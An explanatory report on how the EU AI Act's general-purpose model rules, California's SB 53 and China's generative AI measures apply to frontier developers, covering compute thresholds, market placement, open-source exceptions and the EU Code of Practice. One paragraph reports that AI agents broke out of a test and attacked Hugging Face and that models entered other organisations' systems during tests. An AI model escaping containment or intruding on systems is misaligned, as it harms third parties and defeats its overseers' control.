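# Which AI developers the EU, California and Chinese frontier rules reach

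## What are the three sets of rules, and what makes a developer subject to one?

The European Union, the US state of California and China each have binding rules in force for companies that build large AI models. The EU's rules are in Chapter V of the AI Act, which covers general-purpose AI models. California has the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. China has the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. A company can be subject to all three, one or none of these, depending on how much computation it used for training, how much revenue it has and where it offers the model.

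The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, deals mostly with particular uses of AI, such as systems that sort job applicants. Chapter V covers the general-purpose models that such systems can be built on. Companies that supply these models in the EU must, among other things, give information to the firms that build on them and keep a policy for complying with copyright law. Suppliers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include loss of control over the model. According to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), these duties began on 2 August 2025, though suppliers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission, the EU's executive body, gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. A package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus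 on AI, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change Chapter V's starting date, as the amended text of the European Union's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* confirms.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter predecessor. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It is mainly a disclosure law. The largest developers must publish a document on how they manage catastrophic risk. All developers the law covers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, and they may not punish whistleblowers. According to the opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lawmakers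 wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The thresholds may change, because a state department must review the definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. Only the legislature can adopt the changes, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes.

China's rules are the oldest of the three. Seven central authorities, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures make a provider responsible for the content its service generates, as though the provider had produced it, and set conditions for training data and for the handling of users' information.

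Under Article 17 of the Interim Measures, a service "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment, and its provider must file its algorithm with the regulator. The algorithm filing predates the Measures. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a guide by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, describes it under two earlier sets of rules, one from March 2022 on recommendation algorithms and one from January 2023 on synthetic content. The 2023 rules require filing by companies that supply the technology as well as those that run the service.

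Generative services also go through a separate filing. Providers had completed it for 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's periodic notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). Applications that only call a model someone else has already filed go through a lighter registration with the regulator's local branch, and 955 had done so. As ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes, neither figure is a count of models or companies.

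### The basic concepts

SB 53 applies to "foundation models", which it defines as models trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The AI Act's term, general-purpose AI model, means nearly the same thing. China's definition of generative AI is wider and covers any model or related technology that can generate text, images, audio or video. A model that can only draw cartoon portraits is generative AI in China, but it would probably not meet California's definition, whatever its size.

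Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer used to train a model, and the usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. The EU and California set thresholds in it because it is a rough proxy for capability that a developer can estimate before training starts. Three magnitudes matter:

- 10^23 FLOP is the scale of GPT-3, the 2020 model for which OpenAI reported about 3 × 10^23.
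- 10^25 FLOP is the scale of the leading models of 2023 and 2024. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 for the largest version of Llama 3.1.
- 10^26 FLOP is a scale that developers reached around 2025. Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 3 at several times that figure, and many developers no longer publish the number.

An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training. At that rate, a hundred chips need about a month to perform 10^23 operations. Reaching 10^25 in the same time takes ten thousand chips, and 10^26 takes a hundred thousand. A modest start-up or a well-funded university can therefore reach the lowest threshold, but reaching the highest requires one of the largest computing clusters in the world or a much longer training run.

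Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller data set, to give it a new skill or change how it responds. California adds the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) to that of the original run, so a model can cross the 10^26 threshold after its first training ends. When one company fine-tunes another's model, it can also be unclear which of them is the developer.

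Developers release models in two main ways. With API (application programming interface) access, the model stays on servers the developer controls, and a customer's software sends requests and receives outputs. With an open-weight release, the developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. A developer can cut off API access for one country or customer but cannot recall weights that people have already copied. Under SB 53, both kinds of release count as deploying a model. In China, a company that offers a service through an API is a provider, just like one that offers a consumer chatbot.

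### Activity, size and place

A law of this kind has to specify which activity brings a company under it, how big the model or the company must be, and what connection to the territory is necessary.

| | EU AI Act, Chapter V | California, SB 53 | China, Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Placing a general-purpose AI model on the EU market | Training a frontier model, or starting to train one | Offering a generative AI service to the public |
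| Size of the model | Above 10^23 FLOP as an indication; extra duties presumed above 10^25 | Above 10^26 FLOP | No threshold |
| Size of the company | No threshold | None for the basic duties; further duties above $500 million in annual revenue, affiliates included | No threshold |
| Territorial link | The EU market, wherever the provider is | None stated in the text | The public in mainland China, including for services from abroad |
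| In application since | 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 15 August 2023 |

The 10^23 figure comes from guidelines that the European Commission says are not legally binding, though they will guide its enforcement. The Act's own definition contains no number. The EU's territorial rule is in the Act itself. Article 2, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, whether they are based in the EU or in a third country. SB 53 has no comparable sentence. It defines a frontier developer as a "person" who has trained or begun to train a sufficiently large model, and the definition does not mention where that person is, where the training happened or who uses the product.

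Two cases show how the rules in the table differ. Suppose a company in Shenzhen trains a small chatbot with 10^22 operations and offers it to the Chinese public. China's rules apply from the first day, but the EU's and California's do not. If the same company trains a model with 5 × 10^23 operations and sells access to it in Germany, the EU's basic duties probably apply as well, but the model is still at only 1/200 of California's threshold.

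A San Francisco laboratory that has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations but shown it to nobody outside is already a frontier developer under SB 53, because training such a model is enough. It is outside the Interim Measures, since Article 2 excludes companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Its position in the EU is less clear. It has not yet placed the model on the market, but the Commission expects providers to notify it once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

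### Where the developers are

None of the three tests, as written, depends on where a company is headquartered. Location does affect enforcement, because an authority can act much more easily against a company with offices, staff and bank accounts within its reach.

| Developer | Main models | Headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT | San Francisco, California |
| Anthropic | Claude | San Francisco, California |
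| Google (owned by Alphabet) | Gemini | Mountain View, California |
| Meta | Llama, Muse | Menlo Park, California |
| xAI (owned by SpaceX) | Grok | Palo Alto, California; SpaceX at Starbase, Texas |
| Microsoft | MAI | Redmond, Washington |
| Amazon | Nova | Seattle, Washington |
| Mistral | Mistral | Paris, France |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Hangzhou, China |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Hangzhou, China |
| ByteDance | Doubao, Seed | Beijing, China |
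| Moonshot | Kimi | Beijing, China |
| Zhipu (also Z.ai) | GLM | Beijing, China |
| Baidu | Ernie | Beijing, China |
| Xiaomi | MiMo | Beijing, China |
| MiniMax | MiniMax | Shanghai, China |
| Tencent | Hunyuan | Shenzhen, China |

xAI is the awkward entry. It grew up in California, but SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired it in February 2026, and SpaceX has its headquarters in Texas. Which state counts as its home now depends on whether one looks at the AI business or at the parent. The ownership has a legal consequence of its own, because SB 53's revenue test adds in the revenue of affiliates, and SpaceX's therefore counts towards xAI's total.

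Sixteen of the seventeen companies are American or Chinese. The exception is Mistral, which is French. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) treats even France as having no frontier developer, because outside estimates put Mistral's training compute below California's 10^26 threshold. The EU has some of the most detailed AI rules in the world, but the industry they cover is based almost entirely elsewhere.

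### Covered and compelled

A developer is legally covered when it meets a law's test, and it then has duties under that law whether or not anybody enforces them. It is effectively compelled when an authority has both the legal power and the practical means to penalize it for ignoring those duties. Developers are often legally covered without being effectively compelled.

Between August 2025 and August 2026, providers of general-purpose models had duties under the EU's rules, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, its AI Office can now demand information, demand access to a model for testing, require measures against risk, fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Office still describes "technical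 compliance dialogues" with providers as its first choice, with the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

Views differ on how much pressure this puts on developers. Schwab and colleagues place the EU in a group of jurisdictions that must govern models built elsewhere "by companies it cannot license or tax", and they cite the policy analyst Anton Leicht's view that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. The quoted description seems too strong for Google or Microsoft, which have subsidiaries, customers and assets across Europe. It better fits a company whose only presence in the EU is a model that Europeans can download. An order to withdraw an open-weight model would not remove copies already downloaded.

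California requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report for each new model and to report critical safety incidents, but the statute's section on civil penalties covers only large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million. Only the state's Attorney General can seek these penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The same chapter sets no penalty for smaller frontier developers, although employees who suffer retaliation for reporting dangers can sue. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the most California could fine for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's ceiling of 3% would be $600 million.

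China's regulators have the most power over domestic companies, to which they can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend services. For services from abroad, Article 20 of the Interim Measures provides for "technical measures and other necessary measures", which in practice means blocking. Blocking is effective at keeping a foreign model away from mainland users, but it does little to change how the developer behaves and does no harm to a developer that never wanted Chinese customers.

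## Which developers does the EU AI Act reach?

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to each model separately, so OpenAI can have duties for a model it sells in the EU but none for a model it doesn't offer there.

Under Article 2(1)(a), a provider's duties depend on whether it places its model on the EU market, regardless of where its headquarters and servers are or where it trained the model. For AI systems, meaning finished products built on models, Article 2(1)(c) also covers companies outside the EU when people in the EU use the system's output, but it does not mention models. If a consultancy in New York writes a report with a model sold only in the US and emails it to a client in Madrid, the model's developer probably has no duties under Chapter V.

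The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 doesn't seem to have changed this test. The amended text that Osborne Clarke published keeps the wording on providers in third countries. The main changes described in Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) are later dates for high-risk systems, new prohibitions and stronger enforcement tools. None of these concerns who counts as the provider of a model.

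Most of the difficulty is in the definitions. The European Commission explained how it reads them in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July, two weeks before the duties began. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

### Which models count as general-purpose

Article 3(63) requires that a model "displays significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission tried to make this checkable by setting a figure of 10^23 FLOP of training compute. It based the figure on a recital (an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble) that treats models with at least a billion parameters as general. Training a model of that size on a large amount of data takes roughly 10^23 FLOP. The Commission first proposed a lower figure, but raised it because its example models below 10^23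 FLOP came from academic groups and non-profits that had trained them only for research.

The European Commission gives examples of models that the threshold of 10^23 operations would misclassify. A model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech is outside the definition, even though it produces text and exceeds the threshold tenfold. Models that only play chess or forecast the weather are also outside, which would exclude Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast at any size. A model below the threshold that turns out to be general is inside the definition. This step is rarely in doubt for the leading developers, since all the well-known chat models pass it easily.

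### Who the provider is

Article 3(3) defines a provider as a person or body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The definition includes public authorities, so it can cover a state institute such as Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models.

Under the guidelines, if one company pays another to build a model and then releases it, the company that paid is the provider. A developer that uploads its model to a repository run by someone else is also the provider. For example, DeepSeek publishes models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, and DeepSeek is their provider, not the site. For a consortium, the coordinator is usually the provider, though the European Commission wants to assess each case individually.

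A company that fine-tunes another company's model can also become a provider, but generally only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

### What counts as placing a model on the market

Placing a model on the market means "the first making available" of it on the Union market (Article 3(9)). Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or free (Article 3(10)).

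A free chatbot counts as placed on the EU market, and so do free model weights if a company releases them as part of its business. A model that a university group posts for other researchers may not count, because the group's activity may not be commercial. Only the first supply matters, so a model has only one market placement date, however many products the provider later builds on it.

Recital 97 lists software libraries, APIs, direct downloads and physical copies as ways to place a model on the market. The guidelines add cloud services, copying onto a customer's own infrastructure, web chatbots and mobile apps. The table shows how the main routes apply to models from American and Chinese developers.

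| Route | Example | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| API | OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025 to customers of its API | OpenAI |
| Download from a public repository | DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, with weights on Hugging Face | DeepSeek; Alibaba |
| Cloud service | Anthropic's Claude models, sold through Amazon's Bedrock service | Anthropic |
| Copy on a customer's own infrastructure | Google's Gemini, offered for installation in customers' data centres | Google |
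| Chatbot on the web | DeepSeek's chat site | DeepSeek |
| Mobile app | xAI's Grok app | xAI |
| The provider's own product | Google's Gemini inside Gmail and Google Docs | Google |

The entry for Gmail rests on recital 97 itself. Under that recital, when a provider builds its own model into its own product and puts the product on the market, the model also counts as placed on the market. Without it, Google could have argued that it sells an email service and doesn't supply a model to anyone.

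The European Commission's broadest reading of "placing on the market" can include use inside a company, if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the Union.

How the rule treats services open to the whole world is less clear. The guidelines point to the Commission's *Blue Guide*, its general manual on EU product rules, under which an online offer reaches the Union market if the seller targets buyers there. A website in Italian with prices in euros clearly does. A set of weights that anyone can download, with a description in English and Chinese, is a harder case, because the developer has not aimed it at anybody in particular. The Commission's list includes uploads "for direct download on the Union market", which leaves open whether a worldwide upload is enough. In the Commission's view it very likely is, since otherwise most open-weight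 models would fall outside the rule.

### The presumption of systemic risk

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

Whether a model crosses the compute threshold can depend on which compute is counted. The European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data that is not public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. It need not count compute used for safety tests or failed experiments. If it trains a small model to imitate a larger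 one (distillation), it also need not count the compute used to train the larger "parent" model.

For a few models the developers have published enough detail to check:

- Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, has nearly four times the threshold.
- DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), with 37 billion of the model's parameters active for each one. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so the main run comes to about 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or 3.3 × 10^24. That is a third of the threshold.
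- OpenAI reported about 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, that is about 3 × 10^24.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss partly by distillation, and the compute used to train the larger models it learned from does not count toward the Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. A developer with a very large model can therefore produce smaller ones that are nearly as capable and stay under the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, but it has to act first, whereas above the threshold the provider does.

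Estimates may also be off by 30%. A provider that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 could have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25.

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Since developers allocate computing time long before they use it, the Commission expects them to estimate how much they will use before the main training run starts. The provider can argue in its notification that the model is not among the most advanced, but it bears the burden of proof. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as part of meeting the duties. The duties still apply while the Commission considers the argument.

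The underlying test is whether a model matches the most advanced ones of its day, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier. The European Commission describes the 10^25 threshold as "currently under review" on a fact page for providers. It can change the number by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act.

### Representatives in the EU

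Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a model on the market. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each need one. Stability AI, which makes image generators, would also need one because it is based in London and the United Kingdom has left the EU. Mistral does not, because it is based in Paris.

The representative works under a written mandate from the provider. It checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years after the model reaches the market, and answers the AI Office's requests. The AI Office may write to the representative as well as, or instead of, the provider. If the representative thinks the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

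A company with an Irish subsidiary can appoint the subsidiary as its authorised representative, and one with no European presence can hire a specialist firm. The appointment gives the Commission an address in the EU, which matters most for developers with no staff there. The fines in Article 101 fall on the provider, so the appointment does not give the Commission assets to seize.

### The open-source exception

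Providers of free and open-source models do not have to appoint a representative, keep technical documentation for the authorities, or prepare documentation for companies that build on the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission's reason is that published weights reveal little about that data.

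The conditions are stricter than the everyday meaning of "open source". The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights, the architecture and usage information. A licence does not qualify if it is limited to research or requires further permission above a certain number of users.

The European Commission accepts open-source licence conditions that ensure attribution but rejects restrictions triggered by the number of users. Meta's Llama licences have restricted companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so Llama appears to fall outside the AI Act's open-source exception, although its weights are free to download. DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT licence, so R1 appears to fall within the exception. Moonshot's Kimi K2 is a borderline case. Its licence requires products with over 100 million monthly users,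 or over $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently, which is an attribution condition triggered partly by the number of users. Kimi K2 probably still qualifies, since the condition never stops anyone from using the model.

To keep the exception, the provider also may not charge for the model, and requiring personal data in exchange for it generally counts as charging. The provider may sell optional services, so DeepSeek can sell access through its own API and keep the exception for R1 as long as people can download the weights for free.

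The exception does not cover models with systemic risk. Llama 3.1 405B would have lost it because of its training compute, even if its licence had qualified. A successor to DeepSeek-V3 trained with a little over three times the compute would lose it too, and DeepSeek would then need a representative, full documentation and a process for assessing systemic risks. Public weights make those duties harder to carry out, because a developer cannot monitor or correct copies that run on other people's machines, but the Act makes no allowance for this.

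### Models from before August 2025

Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, such as GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, too late for the extra time unless GPT-5 counts as a continuation of an earlier model.

The European Commission treats a large pre-training run and everything the same provider later develops from it as one model. If the model was released before the cut-off, the extra time to comply also covers its later versions. DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024, then R1 and, in August 2025, V3.1, both of which it built by training V3 further. On the Commission's reading, the three are probably one model, which would give V3.1 until 2027 to comply although it came out after the cut-off.

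The same reading disadvantages providers by raising a model's compute total. If V3, R1 and V3.1 are one model, the operations DeepSeek used for each later stage count toward its total, which the Commission expects providers to keep tracking after release. For most American models, nobody outside the company can tell which pre-training run a version came from, so outsiders cannot work out which deadline applies.

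Providers do not have to retrain old models or remove data from them where that is impossible or disproportionately costly, but they do have to disclose and justify the gaps. A provider that retires an old model before August 2027 may never have to do this.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it acquired them. The date comes from Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, whose firm acts as EU representative for model providers. (A law firm's article on Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported the requests on the 26th.)

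Some of the requests concerned safety. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Other requests concerned copyright and went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Euractiv reported that companies have a legal duty to answer despite the title, although the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for not answering.

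Published counts of the companies that received questions differ. Euractiv and the Mondaq article both report that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions alone. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported on 1 September that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, gave more than 30 as the total for both subjects. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that about 10 firms had received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her figures add up to roughly his, so the total is probably a little over 30.

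The Commission did not publish a list of the companies that received its information requests. A spokesman told Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that they were in the US, Europe and Asia. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Virkkunen later confirmed they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms she did not name. Article 91 lets the Commission request information from providers of general-purpose models, so the Commission evidently considers that these Chinese firms have placed models on the EU market. Publishing open weights would not have exempted them from the copyright questions, because the open-source exception does not cover the training-data summary.

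OpenAI and Anthropic have received the closest attention. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

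The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that it had asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said that both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. Euronews had called the matter an investigation in October, but Virkkunen said in November that requests for information always come first and that investigations are possible afterwards. This suggests that the Commission had not yet opened a formal investigation.

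A model provider that breaches the rules can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* when the powers took effect. The 7% figure in some accounts is the maximum for prohibited practices such as social scoring, where the alternative is €35 million. For developers with turnover below €500 million, the €15 million maximum applies because it is higher than 3% of turnover. For a laboratory with €50 million in turnover, that is 30% of its annual turnover.

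### Staying outside by withholding a model

Under Article 2, most of Chapter V does not apply to a model that its provider has never supplied in the EU, because the provider has not placed it on the market there. The Commission does not dispute this. Regnier said in September that the EU wants the newest models but will not lower its standards to get them, according to Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*.

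Developers have withheld or delayed models in the EU several times:

- Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in some 180 countries in May 2023 and to the EU in July, after questions from the Irish data-protection authority.
- Anthropic launched the Claude chatbot in the US and the UK in July 2023 and in the EU in May 2024.
- OpenAI released its video generator Sora in December 2024 and opened it to EU users at the end of February 2025.
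- Meta refused to license the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 (September 2024) to people living in the EU or companies based there, and did the same for the whole Llama 4 family in April 2025.
- Tencent's licence for Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight model of November 2024, excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

All of these decisions came before Chapter V applied, so they are weak evidence about its effect. Bard was delayed over privacy law. Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment in Europe while it was in dispute with privacy regulators over training on Europeans' posts. Uncertainty about the coming AI rules may have contributed, but its effect is hard to separate from the other causes. All the delayed products arrived after two to ten months, which suggests that large developers regard the EU as too valuable to stay out of for long.

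Meta's and Tencent's terms show how hard it is to keep a model out of the EU completely once its weights are public. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that supplies its model to others outside the EU falls outside the Act only if it has excluded use in the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' products. Tencent's licence comes close to meeting this standard, because it also forbids using the model's output in the excluded territories. Meta's probably does not, because its restriction does not apply to the end users of a product that contains the model. An American company could therefore build Llama 4 into an app and offer the app to Europeans, and Meta might then count as the provider of a model on the EU market.

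Anyone in Paris can download Hunyuan-Large, whatever its licence allows. The Commission has not said in its guidelines whether a developer must also block downloads technically, but a licence that nobody enforces would be a weak basis for claiming that a model is not on the market.

A developer can more easily keep a model out of the EU if it is offered through an API, because the developer can refuse European accounts. But it can be difficult to tell from outside which version of a model Europeans are getting. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission declined to comment when journalists asked in September 2026 about specific model versions and their availability in the EU.

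Withholding one model from the EU does not exempt a company's other models. Meta kept Llama 4 from European licensees, but it had already released Llama 3.1 there, and since March 2025 it has offered its assistant, Meta AI, to users in the EU. Whatever model runs the assistant in Europe is on the market there. To avoid Chapter V, Meta would have to close the assistant to Europeans, and even then its earlier models would have to comply by August 2027.

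## Who has signed the EU Code of Practice, who has not, and does it change who is bound?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that providers can sign to show how they comply with Chapter V of the AI Act. Signing it does not change whether the Act applies to a company. Meta refused to sign, but it has the same duties for a model it offers in the EU as OpenAI, which signed. The two companies differ in how they must prove that they meet those duties, and probably in how many questions the AI Office will ask them.

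The Act provides for a code of practice because its duties are broadly worded, and the European technical standards that would spell them out did not exist when the duties began. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (Farrell and Emborg, 2024) describes the Code as a bridge until those standards arrive. Independent experts wrote it over three drafts and missed the original deadline of May 2025. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that the Code was adequate.

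### The three chapters

The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for every provider of a general-purpose model, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk.

Under the Transparency chapter, a signatory fills in a standard form for each model and keeps it up to date. The form includes the model's size, its training data and the compute used. Some of the answers go to companies that build on the model, and the AI Office can ask for the rest. A provider whose model qualifies for the open-source exception doesn't have these documentation duties, so it has little use for this chapter.

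Signatories of the Copyright chapter commit to crawling only web content they can lawfully access and to obeying machine-readable signals that a site's owner does not want its content used for training. They also commit to reducing the risk that a model reproduces protected works and to naming a contact for complaints. The duty to publish a summary of training data is separate from the Code and applies whether or not a developer signs. The Commission issued a separate template for that summary.

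The Safety and Security chapter is by far the longest. Signatories write a framework for judging systemic risks, test their models against it, report the results to the AI Office and report serious incidents. The framework includes estimates of when a company's models might pass its highest risk tiers, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A provider with no systemic-risk model may also sign this chapter, but must then specify which of its models the chapter will cover.

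### Who is on the list

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies as signatories and added that xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The seventeen leading developers divide as follows.

| Position | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI |
| Signed the Safety and Security chapter only | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent, Xiaomi, Zhipu |

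The other fifteen signatories are mostly smaller companies or ones for which large models are a sideline. IBM, ServiceNow and WRITER are American, and Cohere is Canadian. Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs are German, LINAGORA and Pleias are French, and Almawave, Domyn and Fastweb are Italian. Bria AI, which makes image generators, has Israeli roots. AI Studio Delta, Dweve and Open Hippo are little known.

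A company can be listed without a qualification even if it has not taken on all three chapters. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* that Aleph Alpha had told the AI Office it would endorse the Transparency and Copyright chapters but not the one on systemic risk, because it had stopped developing frontier models. The Commission still lists it the same way as OpenAI. It qualifies xAI's entry, probably because xAI left out two chapters that applied to it, while the one Aleph Alpha left out did not apply.

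Besides Meta and the Chinese developers, the list also leaves out Nvidia (which publishes the Nemotron models), Apple, Stability AI and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. A company could have signed without being listed, because the European Commission said in its FAQ that it would publish the names of "those signatories that agree". There is no sign that any large developer has done this.

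### From 26 names to 21

The Commission announced 26 signatories on 1 August 2025 (Kroet, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*). An undated later version of its page lists 28, not counting xAI. Eight of those are no longer listed: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. AI Studio Delta is the only addition, which brings the total to 21.

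The Commission has not explained the removals, but its rules allow for at least two explanations. Some of the eight may have left, since a signatory may withdraw at any time. The AI Office may also have decided that some were ineligible, because the Code is open only to companies that provide a general-purpose model or might do so in future. None of the eight is known for training large models, which fits the second explanation slightly better, but small companies might also have withdrawn because they decided the paperwork wasn't worth it.

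The European Commission's list was already down to 21 signatories by 1 August 2026, the day before the Commission could start fining providers. The prospect of fines may have prompted the Commission or the signatories to clean up the list, but the removals could equally date from months earlier.

Every large developer that signed in August 2025 was still on the list in September 2026. No report of a later signature or withdrawal had appeared by the end of November.

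### Meta's refusal and xAI's objection

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code. In a statement quoted in Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, he said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", and sided with European companies that had asked for more time to comply.

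Only the complaint about scope matters legally, because a provider that accepts a stricter commitment than the law requires gives something up. The drafters take the opposite position from Kaplan. The law firm Paul, Weiss quotes them as saying that the Code helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones".

The rules on incidents show how both could be partly right. The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines, which run from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some harms to health. Article 73 of the Act also sets a two-day deadline for such disruptions, but only for providers of high-risk AI systems. The Act gives no number of days for systemic-risk models, so in that sense Kaplan has a point. But the AI Office needs some idea of what counts as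 "undue" delay for every provider, whether or not it has signed the Code. If Meta took ten days to report that its model had shut down a power grid, it would have broken no commitment under the Code, but it would still have to persuade the Office that ten days was not too long.

Several companies that signed had similar complaints, so a signature is poor evidence that a company agrees with the rules. According to TechInformed, Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe, particularly through departures from EU copyright law or requirements that expose trade secrets. Microsoft's head of European government affairs said the Act "would benefit from simplification". Mistral signed the Code even though its chief executive had signed an open letter from European companies asking for a delay.

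xAI objected to different parts of the Code. It supported the Safety and Security chapter, which is the most demanding of the three, and said that the other parts would harm innovation. It singled out the copyright provisions as "overreach". The refusal has less effect than the objection might suggest, because xAI must still have a copyright policy and technical documentation for Grok under Article 53. It has given up only the use of the Code to prove that these are good enough.

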